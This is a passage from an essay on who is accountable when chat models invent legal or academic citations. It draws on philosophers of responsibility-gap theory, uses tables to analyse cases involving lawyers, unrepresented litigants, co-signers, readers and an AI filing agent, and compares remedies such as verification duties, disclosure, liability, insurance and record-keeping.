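Unlike the lawyer, the killer also has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a commander who orders a mountain rescue that everyone knows is risky. The injured climber and one of the rescuers die. The commander has to explain the decision even if it was right, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich's argument shows that someone may have to answer for taking a risk, but it leaves open when they also deserve blame.

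Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, sets an even lower bar, arguing that people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right. He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents a second time. They are entitled to an explanation, although it may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed".

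Such an answer may matter a great deal to a grieving family, but it is less useful to a client who has lost a case and wants the lawyer's fee back. The premise about control and knowledge is therefore reasonable for blame, if control over a risk counts as control. It is too strict for the duty to explain, and compensation does not always depend on it, because some product liability laws make manufacturers pay without proof that they were careless.

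### Four kinds of gap

These differences are one reason to divide the problem up. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias dealt with only one of four responsibility gaps. The examples in the last column apply their division to AI-written text.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but a false claim got through |
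| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain their own actions and reasons | An author cannot explain how a claim got into their paper |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's actions to citizens | A ministry cannot tell the public who checked the sources of its draft policy |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | The author leaves the references to the reviewers, and the reviewers leave them to the author |

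One of these gaps can exist without the others. If an author cannot explain their own paper, there is a gap in moral accountability but not in culpability, because they are at fault for submitting a paper they do not understand. A gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs. This gap seems common with references, since most reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey did not check them thoroughly.

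### Whether the submitter could have caught the error

Someone who submits an invented citation could usually have caught the error by searching a catalogue for the work. It is much harder to notice that a real case does not support an argument, especially without legal training.

Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images and is meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. The same difficulty arises when a tenant uses a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer. A court can reasonably expect the tenant to check that a cited case exists, but not to analyse it as a lawyer would.

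A defender of the signing rule could reply that the signer accepted the risk. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for what an autonomous machine does. A senior partner who signs a brief does something similar, and is well paid partly for doing so. But a tenant who must file a document to avoid eviction has no such standing and little choice.

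The person closest to an error can also get too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber car in automated mode, with a human operator on board, that ran over a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. They think the legal process took too narrow a view of who was in control. A junior lawyer who gets 40 citations to check half an hour before a deadline may be in a similar position to that operator, but one who had a week to check them is not.

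Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who write with AI may earn blame for a bad text but little credit for a good one. This difference can be fair, because a writer earns credit through skill and effort but deserves blame for neglecting a duty. Someone who submits a model's draft unread has made little effort and neglected the duty to check it. By the same reasoning, someone who carefully checks and corrects the draft should get some credit for that work.

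### Whether the provider could foresee it

Providers know that their models make mistakes, but not which answers will be wrong. Matthias considers this kind of knowledge inadequate. He writes that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that does not rule out an error, and so it does not settle who is responsible for one.

But such knowledge can be very precise when the numbers are large. Suppose a model writes a million citations a month, each with a 0.1% chance of being invented. If the errors are independent, the provider can expect about 1,000 invented citations a month, with a 95% chance that the total falls between roughly 940 and 1,060. Although the provider cannot foresee which citations will be invented, it can estimate the overall harm well enough to decide whether prevention is worthwhile. A provider that knows this and does nothing has made a choice, much like Himmelreich's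 commander.

Another difference is that the lift keeps learning after it is sold, while a chat model's parameters normally stay fixed between updates. The provider can therefore test the same model that its customers use. Testing will not reveal every error because, as Matthias points out, nobody can read a neural network's knowledge directly from its parameters. But the provider still has more control over a chat model than the manufacturer had over the lift.

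The provider's other defence is that it warned people. Sparrow accepts that when a manufacturer discloses a weapon's limitations, responsibility for them passes to the people who deploy it. A warning therefore cannot by itself leave nobody responsible. If a chatbot's warning was clear enough to excuse the provider, the submitter knew that the citations needed checking, and a warning the submitter could not have understood is a weak excuse. The defence helps to leave no one accountable only when the submitter understood the warning but had no way to act on it.

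Matthias's own account of operating manuals suggests that a general warning may not transfer much responsibility to the user. A manual gives the user control by describing how a device will behave. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. The warning "Answers may be wrong" gives the user little idea of what to expect. A notice that about one in 50 of the product's legal citations is made up, and more for obscure cases, would be much closer to a manual.

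Some errors will remain whatever the provider does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI failures to bridge collapses. Society accepts that a bridge may occasionally fail with no one to blame, if its builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures too, if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this could let engineers decide what counts as safe enough. For instance, a chatbot company could call invented citations unavoidable, even though some research tools already prevent most of them through citation matching.

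### Blaming the model

Sparrow argues that people can hold a machine responsible only if they can punish it, and that they can punish only a being that can suffer. People could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but if it felt nothing, this would only satisfy their desire for revenge. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

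In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates such a gap and describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new kinds of technology. When users correct a model or companies retrain it after an error, their response resembles blame and can improve the model's later answers. But current products still cannot answer for themselves, because a model has no money to repay an opponent and its account of its own mistakes is unreliable, as *Mata v. Avianca* showed.

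People can misuse the claim that no one is accountable as an excuse. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer as one of the barriers to accountability. Blog of the APA (2023) gives the example of a loan applicant, who can ask a human adviser for reasons and complain to a supervisor if the reasons are poor. A computer may give no reasons, which makes it easier for the lender to avoid explaining the decision. Similarly, someone who blames a chatbot for a false citation still hasn't explained why nobody looked for the cited work before filing.

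### Who else could be accountable

Nissenbaum's list also includes the problem of many hands, which arises when so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible. Kiener imagines a self-driving car running software that Carol wrote. The software misclassifies a gap in the fog as clear weather and makes the car speed up. The owner, Dan, has fitted tyres with less grip, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan must still both answer for the whole crash, because the other's contribution excuses neither of them.

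A false citation can have just as many contributors. Suppose the provider's model generated a fake case, a software firm left citation matching out of its research tool, a partner set an impossible deadline, a junior lawyer pasted in the answer, and somebody else signed the filing. According to Kiener, holding everyone responsible is impractical, and picking out a few people arbitrarily is unjust. Courts mostly start with whoever signed, which is not arbitrary if that person had the best chance of catching the error. It can be unfair, though, to a signer who had less chance of catching it than anyone else involved.

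The argument that no one is to blame therefore fails for most invented citations, because the submitter could have caught the error or a company could have prevented it at reasonable cost. The argument is much stronger when everyone took reasonable care and the error was too subtle for a competent reader to notice. Even when someone is to blame, victims can go uncompensated and careless people unpunished.

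### Five cases

All five cases involve a citation that a chat model invented.

| Case | Blame | Compensation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer did not read the brief | No gap | Usually small | Gap only if nobody notices |
| A litigant has no lawyer | Partial gap | Main gap | Usually small |
| A colleague co-signed | No gap, but a risk of unfair blame | Usually small | Possible gap if the signers blame each other |
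| A reader relied on a published citation | No gap | Gap | Main gap |
| An AI agent filed a document unread | Rare gap | Depends on contracts and insurance | Gap if nobody kept records |

Blame is easiest to assign to the lawyer who did not read the brief. The lawyer could have found the error, knew or should have known that models invent cases, and chose to file anyway. The client and the opponent can try to recover their losses from the lawyer. If the opponent and the judge both miss the invented case, nobody is held accountable, even though the lawyer is just as much to blame.

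A litigant without a lawyer deserves some blame for citing a case that does not exist, since a free search would have revealed this. They deserve much less, or none, if the case is real and they misunderstood it, because avoiding that mistake takes training. Suppose the opponent spends $1,500 discovering that a case is invented. The litigant may have no money, and a claim against the provider would face the obstacles to recovering purely financial losses. The opponent then bears the $1,500 loss, even if it is clear who made the mistake.

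A co-signer has usually accepted part of the responsibility knowingly. Even if they never used the chatbot, they can ask who checked the citations and refuse to sign without a good answer, so they control part of the risk. But if a colleague adds a false citation after the co-signer has approved the text, the co-signer has no knowledge of it or control over it, and blaming them would make them a moral crumple zone. The signers may also each claim that checking was the other's job, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

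The reader of a published paper is in a different position because they may be harmed by an error and also later submit a paper themselves. If 40 researchers each spend two hours looking for a cited work that does not exist, they lose 80 hours in total. The author who published the citation is clearly to blame, but no single reader has lost enough to make a claim worthwhile, and most will never report the problem.

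One of the 40 readers might find the work listed in Google Scholar, as some invented works are, and cite it too. Citing a work without reading it is careless, but the fault is slight if the reader searched for it first and cited it only as an example of what the earlier paper relied on. In Kiener's terms, the reader must still answer for passing the error on, and a prompt correction would be enough.

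The last case is closest to the ones that worried Matthias and Sparrow. A law firm lets an AI agent track deadlines, write routine replies and file them under a lawyer's electronic signature. One night it files a reply that cites an invented case. No one was reading that night to catch the error, but someone had decided to let the agent file without review. Himmelreich notes that some theories trace responsibility back to such an earlier choice. On his own view, the lawyer is responsible for taking the risk.

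Sparrow expected the pressure for speed to remove humans from such decisions, since a weapon that waits for approval would lose to one that does not. Law firms face similar but milder pressure. Requiring approval from a human who sees only the agent's summary would not help much. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is still responsible for shooting at a target that an AI system has wrongly labelled as an enemy. A lawyer who approves a brief from a summary relies on the system in much the same way.

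A real blame gap would arise only if the people involved had been more careful. Suppose the firm tested the agent thoroughly, its supplier switched on citation matching, and a lawyer reviewed a sensible sample of the filings. Then, in a filing outside the sample, the agent cites a real case but slightly misstates its holding. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that error, as with Simpson and Müller's bridge, but the opponent still has to pay someone to find it.

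### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Gap it mainly closes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | Blame | Some people cannot do the check |
| Disclosure of AI use | Enforcement, slightly | Does not show what anyone checked |
| Shared liability | Compensation | Companies may dispute every claim |
| Insurance | Compensation | Gives people little reason to check |
| Records of who checked what | Enforcement | People can fill them in without checking |

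A duty to verify closes the blame gap because anyone who skips the check is at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest a useful limit on such duties. They want every AI system to have at least one person who understands its abilities and limits, knows that others may hold them responsible, and can meet that responsibility. A senior lawyer fits this description but many tenants do not, so a court could require people without lawyers only to confirm that each cited case exists.

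Disclosure helps a reader decide where to look for errors, but a statement that the author "used AI" helps little because it could mean anything from corrected spelling to an invented reference list. Authors may even treat such a statement like a chatbot's disclaimer, believing that disclosing the risk passes the duty to check on to the reader. "A model suggested references 12 to 20, and I have read all of them" is far more informative, and it makes it easier to hold the author accountable if the statement is false.

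Shared liability gives the companies a reason to prevent errors only if their share is large enough. Suppose a software firm's customers file 10,000 documents a year, 100 of them contain an invented case, and each of those costs other people $3,000, for a total loss of $300,000. Citation matching would prevent all of these losses and cost the firm $200,000 a year. If the firm pays a third of the losses, or $100,000, it saves money by leaving matching out. Unless customers would pay extra for the feature, matching would save the firm money only if its share were more than two thirds.

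Insurance can pay victims even when nobody is at fault, and Matthias mentions it, along with taxation, as a way society already spreads the cost of such accidents. With the same invented figures, covering the whole loss would cost $30 per document, before the insurer's expenses. But insurance would hardly affect how people behave. If checking removed nine in ten errors, an insurer could charge a careful lawyer $3 instead of $30, and the $27 saved would pay for less than ten minutes of the lawyer's time at $300 an hour.

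Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a related objection to schemes that pay victims without finding fault. Such schemes can draw attention away from who acted wrongly and how to prevent the next error, and a rich company may treat the payments as a business cost. A fund could reduce this problem by paying the victim first and then recovering the money from anyone who was careless, but it would need evidence of who did what.

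Records can provide that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that when something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, and that responsibility is harder to assign in a complex system. For the draft with five citations, a useful record would show who looked up each work, where and when, and whether they read the passage it supports. The entry for the fifth citation might read "searched two catalogues, not found, removed". Such a record would also protect a co-signer whose colleague added a citation afterwards.

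The weakness is that someone can tick a box without reading the case. Asking for a page number and a short quotation from each source would make it harder for a person to enter something false by accident, but a model could fill in those fields too. An opponent or editor would still need to check a few entries at random. For an AI agent, the firm should also record who allowed it to file without review and what tests that person had seen, because the agent's log covers only what happened after that decision.
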